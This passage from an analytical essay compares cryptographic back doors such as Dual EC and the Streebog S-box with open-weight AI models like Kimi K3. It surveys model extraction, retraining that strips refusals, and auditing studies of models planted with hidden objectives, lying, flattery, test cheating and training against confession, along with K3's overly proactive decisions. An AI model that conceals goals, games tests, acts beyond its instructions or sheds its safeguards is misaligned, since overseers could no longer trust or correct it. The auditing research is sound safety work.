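The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state, so the attacker can predict all later output. The 16 missing bits have only 65,536 possible values. About half of these do not give a point on the curve, and the attacker can check the rest against the next few bytes of output. Shumow and Ferguson (2007), in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, tried this with a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. Secure web connections send about that many random bytes unencrypted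 before using later ones for secret keys.

A reviewer cannot tell from P and Q whether anyone knows *d*. The curve has a prime number of points, so a suitable *d* exists for every Q that a designer could publish. A dishonest designer can pick a secret number *e*, publish Q = *e*P and easily calculate *d* from *e*, while an honest one can derive Q from a public phrase with a scrambling function and never learn *d*. The two points would look equally random. Even a reviewer who somehow calculated *d* would not have shown that the designer had it, because the coordinates do not show how Q was made.

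Private emails contained some evidence about how Q was made. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the number *e*. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey wrote a decade later that he had missed the significance.

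By early 2005 two researchers at Certicom had also discovered the attack, and Kelsey says that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to a standards committee that year. NIST responded with an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but the same standard included advice against doing so and made products that did ineligible for government certification.

Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse NIST of planting anything and said they did not know whether the designer had the secret number. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and kept the generator.

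Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, although most cryptographers at the time assumed that nobody would use it. A widely sold software library from RSA Security used it by default. In September 2013 newspapers reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw. Reuters reported in December that the agency had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST advised against using the generator as soon as the first reports appeared. NIST (2014) announced in April that it had removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, and made the removal final the following year.

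The real *d* has never become public, so Bernstein and other researchers had to substitute their own points to test the attack on actual software. A cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state in between a few seconds and about three hours, or longer where the software mixed in extra data that the attacker had to guess. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use different points. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or the reported payment. The case against the NSA is strong, but it rests on documents and conduct, since the mathematics shows only that a back door was possible.

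Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, admitted that people had identified the possible back door while NIST was still writing the standard. He blamed the failure partly on NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and partly on editors who ignored or played down outside criticism. Public review did let outsiders find the problem from the published text, but it took a leak to get the generator withdrawn.

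### A Russian table with a hidden pattern

Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Both algorithms use the same S-box, a substitution table with 256 entries. In a memo to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 2, an international standards group, the designers wrote that they had found the table in 2007 by "pseudorandom search", looking for one that resisted differential and linear attacks.

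The French cryptographer Léo Perrin and two colleagues had already found two ways to rebuild this table from simpler parts. Perrin then found a third, which he named TKlog in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019). In a finite field with 256 values, every nonzero value is a power of one fixed value, and its logarithm is the exponent. TKlog divides the logarithm of the input by 17. When the remainder is not zero, the output is the XOR of two values, one of which depends only on the quotient and the other only on the remainder. Perrin published a short program that reproduces all 256 entries from this rule and 20 small constants, so nobody can reasonably dispute that the structure exists.

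In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin calculates that about 2⁸²·⁶ of the roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways of rearranging 256 values produce a table of the TKlog type. The chance that a random table would be of this type by coincidence is therefore about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹, which he compares to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Coincidence remains an implausible explanation even after allowing for the fact that Perrin calculated the odds after finding the pattern, and that an enormous number of other patterns would have surprised him too. The designers also say that they searched for a good table instead of taking the first one. But even testing 2⁸⁰ independent random tables, which would have been far beyond their means, would have raised the chance of ever finding a TKlog to only about 2⁻¹⁵²¹. Perhaps the designers chose at random within the TKlog family, but then their description left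 out the restriction to that family, which is the most important fact about the choice.

The AES S-box also has a strong structure, which isn't necessarily a flaw, but its designers disclosed the structure and gave reasons for it. Perrin is worried because one known kind of back door requires an S-box that maps neat groups of inputs to neat groups of outputs, and the Russian table does something similar but not identical. He has found no attack. The Russian table's designers insist that the pattern is accidental, and the man said to have designed it told Perrin in 2019 that he had lost the program that generated it. Perrin says he does not know whether the table contains a back door and does not think users need to know. He recommends avoiding both algorithms until the designers explain their whole design process.

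### Nothing up my sleeve

The usual remedy is to derive constants from a simple public rule, such as taking the first digits of pi or hashing a short phrase. Cryptographers call the results "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the magician's gesture of showing an empty sleeve. This would have worked well for Dual EC. Kelsey notes that NIST's standards included a way to choose P and Q so that the designer could prove they knew no back door, though apparently nobody used it.

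The weak point is that the designer still chooses the rule. The designer can choose the starting number (pi rather than the square root of two, for example), the hash function, the way to write the number in bits, and what to do if the first result is unsuitable. Ten plausible options for each of these four choices give 10,000 rules, and the public sees only the one the designer picked.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the arithmetic for elliptic curves. If a secret weakness affects a fraction ε of curves, a designer who can choose among N curves finds a weak one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is roughly Nε when that product is small. For a one-in-a-million weakness, the chance is about 1 per cent with 10,000 curves to choose from and about 63 per cent with a million. Researchers demonstrated the problem with curves whose published numbers contain the string BADA55.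 In a passage reproduced by the blog Financial Cryptography, they explain that they chose the string in advance and then adjusted the supposedly innocent choices until it appeared.

This trick lets a designer search only for weaknesses that the designer can recognise and that are common enough to find. It would not have produced the secret number *d* in Dual EC, because finding *d* for a point derived by hashing would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers also tolerate some unexplained constants. P-256 is widely used even though its designers derived the curve from a starting value whose origin remains unexplained. Kelsey said in 2015 that there were no known attacks of cryptographic significance on NIST's curves.

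Cryptographers are suspicious of unexplained constants even when every digit is public, but the digits alone do not show whether replacing them would make a system safer. Replacing the DES tables with random ones would have weakened DES, cutting the messages needed for a differential attack from 2⁴⁷ to about a million or fewer. In Dual EC, replacing Q with a freshly generated random point would have shut out anyone who knew *d*.

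The weights of an AI model are also published numbers, and they come without individually stated reasons.

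## What an open-weight release contains and what could serve as its key

How closely a model's weights resemble a cipher's constants depends partly on what the developer publishes with them. Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the July 2026 dispute, is a useful example because it was the largest open-weight model yet and its developer, Moonshot AI, published a good deal besides the weights.

### The contents of Kimi K3

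Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, according to the page that accompanies the model. Each layer but one contains 896 small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a routing step chooses 16 experts in each of these layers, so processing a token uses only about 104 billion of the weights.

The download contains 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes. In Moonshot AI's file listing, the weights fill 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes each. Five Python files, totaling 62 kilobytes, handle settings, images and the format of conversations.

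Moonshot also released engineering tools. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast code for the model's attention mechanism, a library for spreading the experts over many chips, and software for running AI agents at scale. In the study notes *Kimi K3*, Diogenes counts six such repositories under standard open-source licences, while the weights carry Moonshot's own stricter licence. Moonshot withheld its training datasets and described only how it had collected them. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, nobody could reproduce the model from scratch with what Moonshot released.

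| Component | What outsiders received |
|---|---|
| Weights | All 2.8 trillion |
| Architecture | A configuration file, a table of dimensions, and code for the new attention mechanism |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads | Working Python code |
| Technical report | 47 pages on architecture, training and test results |
| Training code | Several important tools, but no complete pipeline |
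| Training data | A description of how Moonshot collected it |

### Size and separable parts

At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would be about eleven billion times the size of the 256-byte S-box in AES. Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits each, so the actual download is about six billion times the size of the S-box. Someone who read one parameter a second without a break would finish in about 89,000 years.

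Running the model is also expensive. A laptop can check the S-box against every input difference in under a second, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3. In the blog post *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter*, Gupta concludes that most teams can audit and adapt open weights at this scale but not run them. This seems too generous about auditing, because most ways of auditing a model involve running it. A team that cannot afford to buy or rent the chips can do little with the file.

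People do review very large programs, however, so size alone doesn't settle the matter. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has about 40 million lines of code, which would take more than a year to read at a line a second. Reviewers divide it up instead of reading it from end to end. The code that checks whether a user may open a file, for example, has a name, a stated purpose and a limited number of connections to everything else. A reviewer can check whether it does what it should and test it with difficult cases. A large program can also come closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's ideal of a small and simple protection mechanism by keeping its security checks in one small part.

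K3 also has parts, with 896 experts in each of 92 layers, or 82,432 experts of roughly 33 million weights each. But the experts are identified only by number, and no programmer assigned them functions. The routing developed during training, and Moonshot's balancing method was meant to keep the experts evenly busy so that the hardware is used efficiently. A reviewer who examines expert 500 in layer 40 has no description of its intended function to check it against. The model's refusal of dangerous requests is not stored in a separate file either. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's parts do after training, but their results vary greatly between behaviours.

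### Weights as the design

Supporters of open weights usually treat the weights as the counterpart of a cipher's published design. The July 2026 letter's comparison with open-source software rests on this assumption, which has some merit. The weights and the architecture together determine what the model computes. Anyone with enough hardware can reproduce its behaviour without asking permission, even after the company that released it loses interest or goes bankrupt. Rival teams can also be sure that they are examining the same model, whereas a company that offers a model only through its own servers can change it overnight. The short AES specification had the same advantage of giving every team the same thing to examine.

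The comparison weakens when a reviewer looks for the reasons behind the design. K3 does have a design rationale, and parts of it are as easy to check as anything in the AES documents. Diogenes explains one example. K3's attention mechanism fades older information by multiplying it by a decay factor, and the fastest way to calculate this also needs the factor's reciprocal. In an earlier design, the reciprocal could grow until it overflowed the chip's number format. Moonshot therefore stopped the logarithm of the decay from falling below −5 per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the total cannot fall below −80, so the reciprocal cannot exceed e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. This is within the 16-bit format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

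The report also explains that the part that processes images was trained from scratch because the usual ready-made starting point made training less stable. Both are good engineering reasons, but they concern the speed and stability of the computation, so verifying them would not show a reviewer whether K3 will help a customer commit fraud.

One flaw that Moonshot AI disclosed shows how little the design documents help with behaviour. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company warned of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear or a small problem comes up. It blamed the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training and advised users to write stricter instructions for the model. A designer can identify and replace a weak component in a cipher, whereas Moonshot named a probable cause in the training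 and offered users a remedy that leaves the weights unchanged.

A reviewer also has very little to compare the weights with, whereas IBM had published requirements for the MARS lookup table. K3's page reports scores on dozens of tests of reasoning, programming, office work and vision, but it does not specify what the model must never do or report how often K3 refuses dangerous requests. Diogenes mentions a separate evaluation of K3's hacking abilities. Such scores describe how the weights performed on particular questions, but they do not set a requirement that a reviewer could show the weights violate.

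### Weights as unexplained constants

It may be more accurate to regard the architecture as the design and the weights as an enormous table of unexplained constants inside it. Reviewers can try every attack they know, as they could with the DES tables before 1994, but even if every attack fails, they still won't know how the numbers were produced or what other effects the numbers might have.

Cryptographers' usual precaution of deriving constants from a source such as the digits of pi does not work for model weights. A cipher designer can do this because many different values would serve equally well, but no such rule would produce a useful language model. If someone replaced K3's weights with digits of pi, the architecture would still run, but the output would be gibberish. The only rule that produces the real weights is the training recipe, and Moonshot published only part of it.

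Weights also make up a far larger share of K3 than constants do of DES or Dual EC. DES has 512 table entries and Dual EC has two suspicious points, while K3's weights are about 25 million times the size of the five small Python files in its download. In DES and Dual EC, the rest of the algorithm makes clear what the constants are for. A reviewer can see from the structure of DES that its tables have to hide differences between messages, and so can write a test and run it on all eight. K3's architecture gives no comparable guidance, because the same architecture with other weights could be a translator, a chess player or a model that generates lies about one particular company. Almost everything a reviewer cares about depends on the weights, so calling them constants inside a design understates their importance.

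A cipher's designers can also know why its tables contain the values they do. Coppersmith could explain the DES tables once he was free to speak. The designers of the Russian S-box presumably know more than they have said, so Perrin's demand that they explain their design process is reasonable. Moonshot's engineers could describe how they trained K3, but they could not say why a given weight has its value, because nobody chose it.

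Often there may be no specific reason for a weight's exact value. In the later stages of training, Moonshot taught K3 to work with weights rounded to four bits, which allow only 16 values before scaling. A model that tolerates such coarse rounding does not depend on the exact value of most of its weights. By contrast, changing a single entry of the AES S-box would give two inputs the same output, and the receiver could no longer decrypt reliably. The useful questions about a model concern what large groups of weights do together, and the history of suspicious constants offers few methods for answering them.

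### Weights as the key

Some cryptographers and machine learning researchers have compared the two systems in a way that is much less favourable to open release, because it treats the weights as the key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argues that stealing a model by querying it is really codebreaking. In a cipher, as Shannon described it, the key *k* selects one function Eₖ from a public family. The full set of a neural network's weights, θ, likewise selects one function f_θ from the family that the architecture defines. An attacker who chooses inputs, sees the outputs and tries to work out θ is doing much the same as a codebreaker who chooses messages and tries to work out *k*.

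A small example shows how such a theft can succeed. Suppose a secret network has one input, *x*, and computes 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4). The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the outputs 0, 0, 6 and 12. After a few more queries, the attacker sees that the output stays at zero until *x* reaches 2 and then rises by 6 for every unit, and writes down 6 × max(0, *x* − 2). This formula computes the same function as the secret network, although the numbers in it are different.

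Carlini and his co-authors did this for networks with many inputs and several layers, built from units that are either off or on, like the one in the example. They look for an input at which exactly one unit switches, then measure how the slope of the output changes there in each direction. This reveals that unit's weights up to a scaling factor. Once they have the whole first layer, they strip it off and start on the next, much as a codebreaker removes the outer rounds of a cipher. Using about three million queries and less than an hour, they copied a network of 100,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

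The same attack would not work on a frontier model like K3 as it stands, because it needs units whose response consists of straight lines, and K3's units respond along smooth curves. The extracted network was also 28 million times smaller than K3. The attackers knew the architecture, which is Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system, but they also saw every output to full precision. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that it would be surprising if a neural network's weights stayed secret by accident, since cryptographers spent decades learning to build ciphers that do not reveal their keys, whereas developers design networks to be accurate.

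If the weights are the key, an open release publishes the key. Kerckhoffs's principle would not support such a release, since the key is the one thing it allows a designer to hide. This reading fits the behavior of closed developers, who guard their weights but discuss architectures more freely. It also fits a privacy risk, since Carlini and colleagues point out that someone with full access to a language model can sometimes extract sensitive text from its training data, such as credit card numbers.

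But the weights make a bad key. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that an officer could remember and change at will. K3's weights are about 100 billion times as long as an AES key, and changing them requires another costly training run. Any random 128 bits will work as an AES key, but almost any random set of weights is useless. Decrypting with an AES key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense, whereas a slightly inaccurate copy of a model works nearly as well as the original. Reviewers can also judge AES without seeing anyone's key, because the key is not part of the cipher's design, but they can learn almost nothing about K3's behaviour from its architecture without the weights.

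These mismatches arise because Kerckhoffs's principle requires a clear line between what is public and what is secret, and model weights belong on both sides of it. Reviewers need to see the weights more than any other part, but releasing them gives up control. Hall and colleagues observe that a security system usually has a clear boundary between its design and the private data inside it, and that AI blurs this boundary because a model's training data is closely tied to its performance.

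### Whether safety survives publication

Kerckhoffs's condition is that a system can fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. We can apply it to a whole model without deciding which part is the key, but the result depends on who the enemy is. A company that runs K3 on its own machines to summarise contracts loses nothing when strangers have the same weights, and it gains some privacy because its contracts stay on those machines. The trouble comes from people who want the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

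Encryption is designed to protect a sender and receiver from an outsider who lacks the key. A safeguard inside a downloaded model has to work against the model's own user, who controls the computer and has everything on it, including any key. Copy protection for films has the same problem, since the viewer's machine must be able to unscramble the film. Hall and colleagues name copy protection as an area where designers still commonly rely on obscurity.

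*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well the usual safeguards work. Many developers place filters around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filters out. Developers also train the model to refuse, which puts the safeguard in the weights. Further training can undo this, and people have published thousands of variants of open models specifically to remove such refusals. *Beyond the Binary* adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. A licence can forbid misuse, but according to the same report, developers probably can't enforce one often.

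Kerckhoffs's requirement that keys be replaceable is even harder to apply to open weights. He accepted that keys would leak, and his remedy was to change them. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 with its closed model GPT-4o. After outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company returned everyone to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not take back copies already downloaded.

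Computer security has had irreversible releases before. In the 1990s and 2000s, organisations published supposedly anonymous records of patients, film viewers and others, and researchers then showed how to identify people in them. Hall and colleagues describe this as a success for open research because organisations became more careful about what they published. They also note that nobody could unpublish the data. The added caution did little to help people whose records were already public.

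One kind of protection in machine learning passes Kerckhoffs's test. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) examines how each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles applies to AI. He notes that researchers mostly design privacy mechanisms to give guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows or can do. His example is differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect a result. If a developer trains a model this way, the limit still holds after the weights become public. But this guarantee covers only what the model reveals about its training records. Nobody has a comparable guarantee that a model will keep refusing to help with a crime after its new owner has retrained it.

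### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

The most promising way to make a safeguard last is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the developer removes the relevant texts before training, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and computation.

Casper and colleagues report that several research teams in 2025 used this method to greatly reduce models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one project, led by Kyle O'Brien, the filtering used less than one per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The evidence suggests the protection lasts longest when developers filter out a whole scientific field. Filtering is much less effective for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies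 such as rudeness and willingness to answer harmful requests.

The results are mixed even for biology. A team that tried filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but they cannot compare the attempts properly because developers often do not report how much data they removed. O'Brien co-wrote this review, so it is not fully independent of his project, though it does report the contrary result and the drawbacks. Filtering may be unsuitable for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

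The paper argues that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". Cryptographers accept the same limit with AES, since an attacker with enough time could try every key. Papernot recommends judging protections for AI similarly, by comparing the resources needed to defeat them with those the attacker has.

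The two cases differ in how much work an attack takes and how good the evidence for that is. Trying half of all the 128-bit keys would take trillions of years on hardware far beyond any that exists, and the counting argument about active S-boxes rules out an important shortcut for every attacker. For a filtered model, researchers can only report how much retraining their own attempts needed. The next attacker may have a better method, and any method that works will work on every copy already downloaded. Retraining a published model will also get cheaper as computing does.

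### Closed models and obscurity

Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models do no better by Kerckhoffs's standard. The safety of a closed model depends partly on keeping an enormous file secret, and Kerckhoffs distrusted secrets like this, which many people have to handle and which are hard to replace quickly. Thieves who took the weights of a leading closed model could leave out the filters and train away the refusals, just as the owner of a downloaded copy can.

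Papernot gives two reasons why secrecy adds only limited security. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Second, attackers can query a hidden model, train a substitute on its answers, and search the substitute for inputs that cause errors. Many of those inputs also fool the original, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. He wrote in 2018, mainly about models that sort inputs into categories. His argument shows that hiding a model is a poor way to stop people from tricking it. It is weaker as a case for publication, since someone who can trick a closed model still has to get past the company's other defences each time.

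Operators now copy models through queries on an industrial scale, if Anthropic is right. According to Gupta, the company told the US Senate in June 2026 that operators connected to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which might easily pass for ordinary use. The alleged purpose was distillation, training one model on another's answers, which transfers some of the original model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic was accusing a competitor, but if its figures are roughly right, keeping the weights secret did not stop some of Claude's abilities from spreading.

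The signatories of the July 2026 letter also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, because its problem showed up in ordinary conversations, where outside testers noticed it without having the weights. Outsiders also face nontechnical obstacles. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many leading AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. By contrast, researchers do not need Moonshot's cooperation to publish an unflattering study of K3.

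Customers of a hosted model sign in with a password or access code, which is short, secret and easy to replace, and so comes closer to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense than anything inside the model. The company can cancel these credentials, and can change its filters the same afternoon. A released model has no equivalent. The credentials protect the service but leave the weights as a large secret behind it, so the arrangement fails badly if the weights leak. Even then, a theft gives the model to one group, at some risk and expense, whereas a release gives it to everybody. The failings of closed models are a reason to want safeguards that do not depend on secrecy, but they do not make a released model any safer.

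### Lessons from computer security

Hall and colleagues find three parallels between computer security and AI that do not depend on deciding what corresponds to a key. The first concerns systems too complicated to describe completely. For these, security engineers write a threat model, which states what the system should withstand, under which conditions, and what it does not protect against. AI researchers have said more about what their systems achieve than about what they leave unprotected. K3's release announcement, for example, lists three limitations, but a reader who thinks of a new danger cannot look up whether Moonshot considered it.

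Their second parallel is the value of inviting outsiders to look for faults and having a settled procedure for reporting them. Security researchers once risked lawsuits for this work, and sometimes still do, but many companies now pay them for it. The last parallel is public trust. Hardly anyone who uses encrypted messaging could check the cipher, and AI systems that these same people cannot avoid will increasingly make decisions about them. In both cases the public depends on other people's checks, and the companies have little commercial reason to make checking easy.

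These similarities are mostly in how people organise their work around a system, while the differences that Hall and colleagues list are mostly in the systems themselves. Besides the entanglement of design and training data, they discuss the measures that developers use to train and judge a model. Reviewers need to know these measures to understand the model, but publishing them makes them easier to game, and a measure stops being useful once people game it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing how a system works does not in itself make it work less well.

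Reporting a flaw is also harder. If a model has memorised private records, the finder might owe a warning to the developer, the company that owns the data or the people in it, and their interests may conflict. Open weights also complicate the timing. In ordinary software, the finder usually tells the developer privately and waits for a repair before publishing, so that users can protect themselves first. Moonshot could repair a flaw in K3 and release new weights, and careful users would switch. But anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the old copy and could learn how from the published account.

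## What reviewers have learned from having the weights

Reviewers of an open-weight model can test its outputs, watch its activations, or read its weights. A toy network that computes 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4) shows the difference. Testing the output for *x* = 3 gives 6. Watching the activations also reveals the intermediate value, 2, which the network multiplies by 3. Reading the weights is enough to work out that the output is zero for every *x* up to 2. Only this last kind of conclusion resembles the counting argument for AES, because it covers inputs that nobody has run.

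Nobody can read a whole language model in this way. Reviewers instead use the weights to run the model on their own machines, where they can record and alter its activations and control exactly what text goes in. Almost all the white-box evidence so far therefore concerns activations.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to detect one property in another model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results to get a score, such as how likely a reply is to be a lie. To train it, the auditor needs many replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. A training program adjusts the multipliers until the scores fit the labels.

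*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses probes to measure what model access, data and computing power each add to an audit. Its lie-detection tests used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and a public collection of their replies. A hidden instruction had told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

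Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 labelled replies but no activations. With activations from a single layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These scores held only for the kind of lie on which Goyal and colleagues had trained the probes. The researchers also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has mentioned a harmful purpose. On these, the average score with the most data and full access to activations fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probes ranked the lie higher about two times in three. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.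 Extra training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of the instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason.

Access mattered much less when they estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. That gap is a difference between average outputs, so more queries helped more than access to the model's internals. In a third experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes that used only the model's yes-or-no predictions could not detect this, while access to activations helped considerably. Reviewers who have downloaded the weights do not need this test because they run the model themselves, an advantage of open weights that requires no interpretability.

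### Sparse autoencoders and the auditing game

A probe answers only the question that its trainer chose. Sparse autoencoders are meant to turn up things that nobody thought to ask about. They rewrite a model's activations at one point, a long list of numbers *h*, as a weighted sum of directions:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

A training program learns the directions *d* from a large sample of activations. There can be more than 100,000 directions, but the program allows only a small number to be active at once. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or flattery. To name a direction, a person or another AI model looks at the texts that activate it most and notes what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the training does not supply these names, and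 a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another.

The best-known test of such tools is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to please the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model through an online service failed. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped.

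This result is limited evidence for white-box access, though it is often quoted as support, because only one team lacked that access. The winning teams also had the training data, so the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the weights. Most open-weight releases come without the data, which leaves their reviewers with less to work with than those teams had.

AuditBench provides a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour.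 It did this 16 times for every model and set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
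| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue. Raw completion drops the conversation format and has the model continue a piece of text. Neither requires activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box methods. But both require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Anyone who holds the weights has this control, while users of a closed model have it only if the host allows it. On a service that offered only ordinary chat, the investigator would have reached only 35.5 per cent. The best black-box results therefore also support open weights, unless the host provides equivalent access.

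The white-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points, probably because they distracted the investigator from more productive questions. For the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

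One model had a hidden hostility to AI regulation, which plain chat exposed in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because directions related to governance and regulation led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But prefilling and raw completion with a helper each exposed the hostility in 15 runs. Another model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder found directions related to programming contest formats. This was a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

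### Comparing two models

Finding what has changed between two models can be easier than explaining one of them from scratch. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with the originals from which they were made:

1. They gave both models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
2. For the first five tokens of each, they recorded the activations in the middle layer and subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's.
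3. They averaged the differences at each position. Effects specific to one text largely cancel out, so the average shows what fine-tuning has added everywhere.
4. They translated the average into the words it most favours. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change.

In one experiment, a model had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers but had developed a preference for cats through a known side effect of training. The text used for the comparison was unrelated to cats, but the words recovered included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about cats and coffee.

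Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without the information did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. This is one of the clearest successes for white-box review, although the method also needs the original model's weights.

The traces seem to come from training on one narrow subject. Since all the examples share a theme, the model can do better on them by applying that theme everywhere. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject reduced the traces sharply. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces after the kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, which matters most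 in an ordinary release.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Theirs reserved some directions for each model and shared the rest between them. After training it on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen, they found a direction in Qwen associated with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they strengthened the direction and answered more truthfully when they reversed it. They also found a direction for American exceptionalism in Llama. In a second comparison, they found another pro-Party direction in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen, so it is not an independent case.

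The models were ordinary public releases, and nobody had planted these behaviours for the experiment. Earlier work had suggested looking for the political directions, but Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected to find a direction in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

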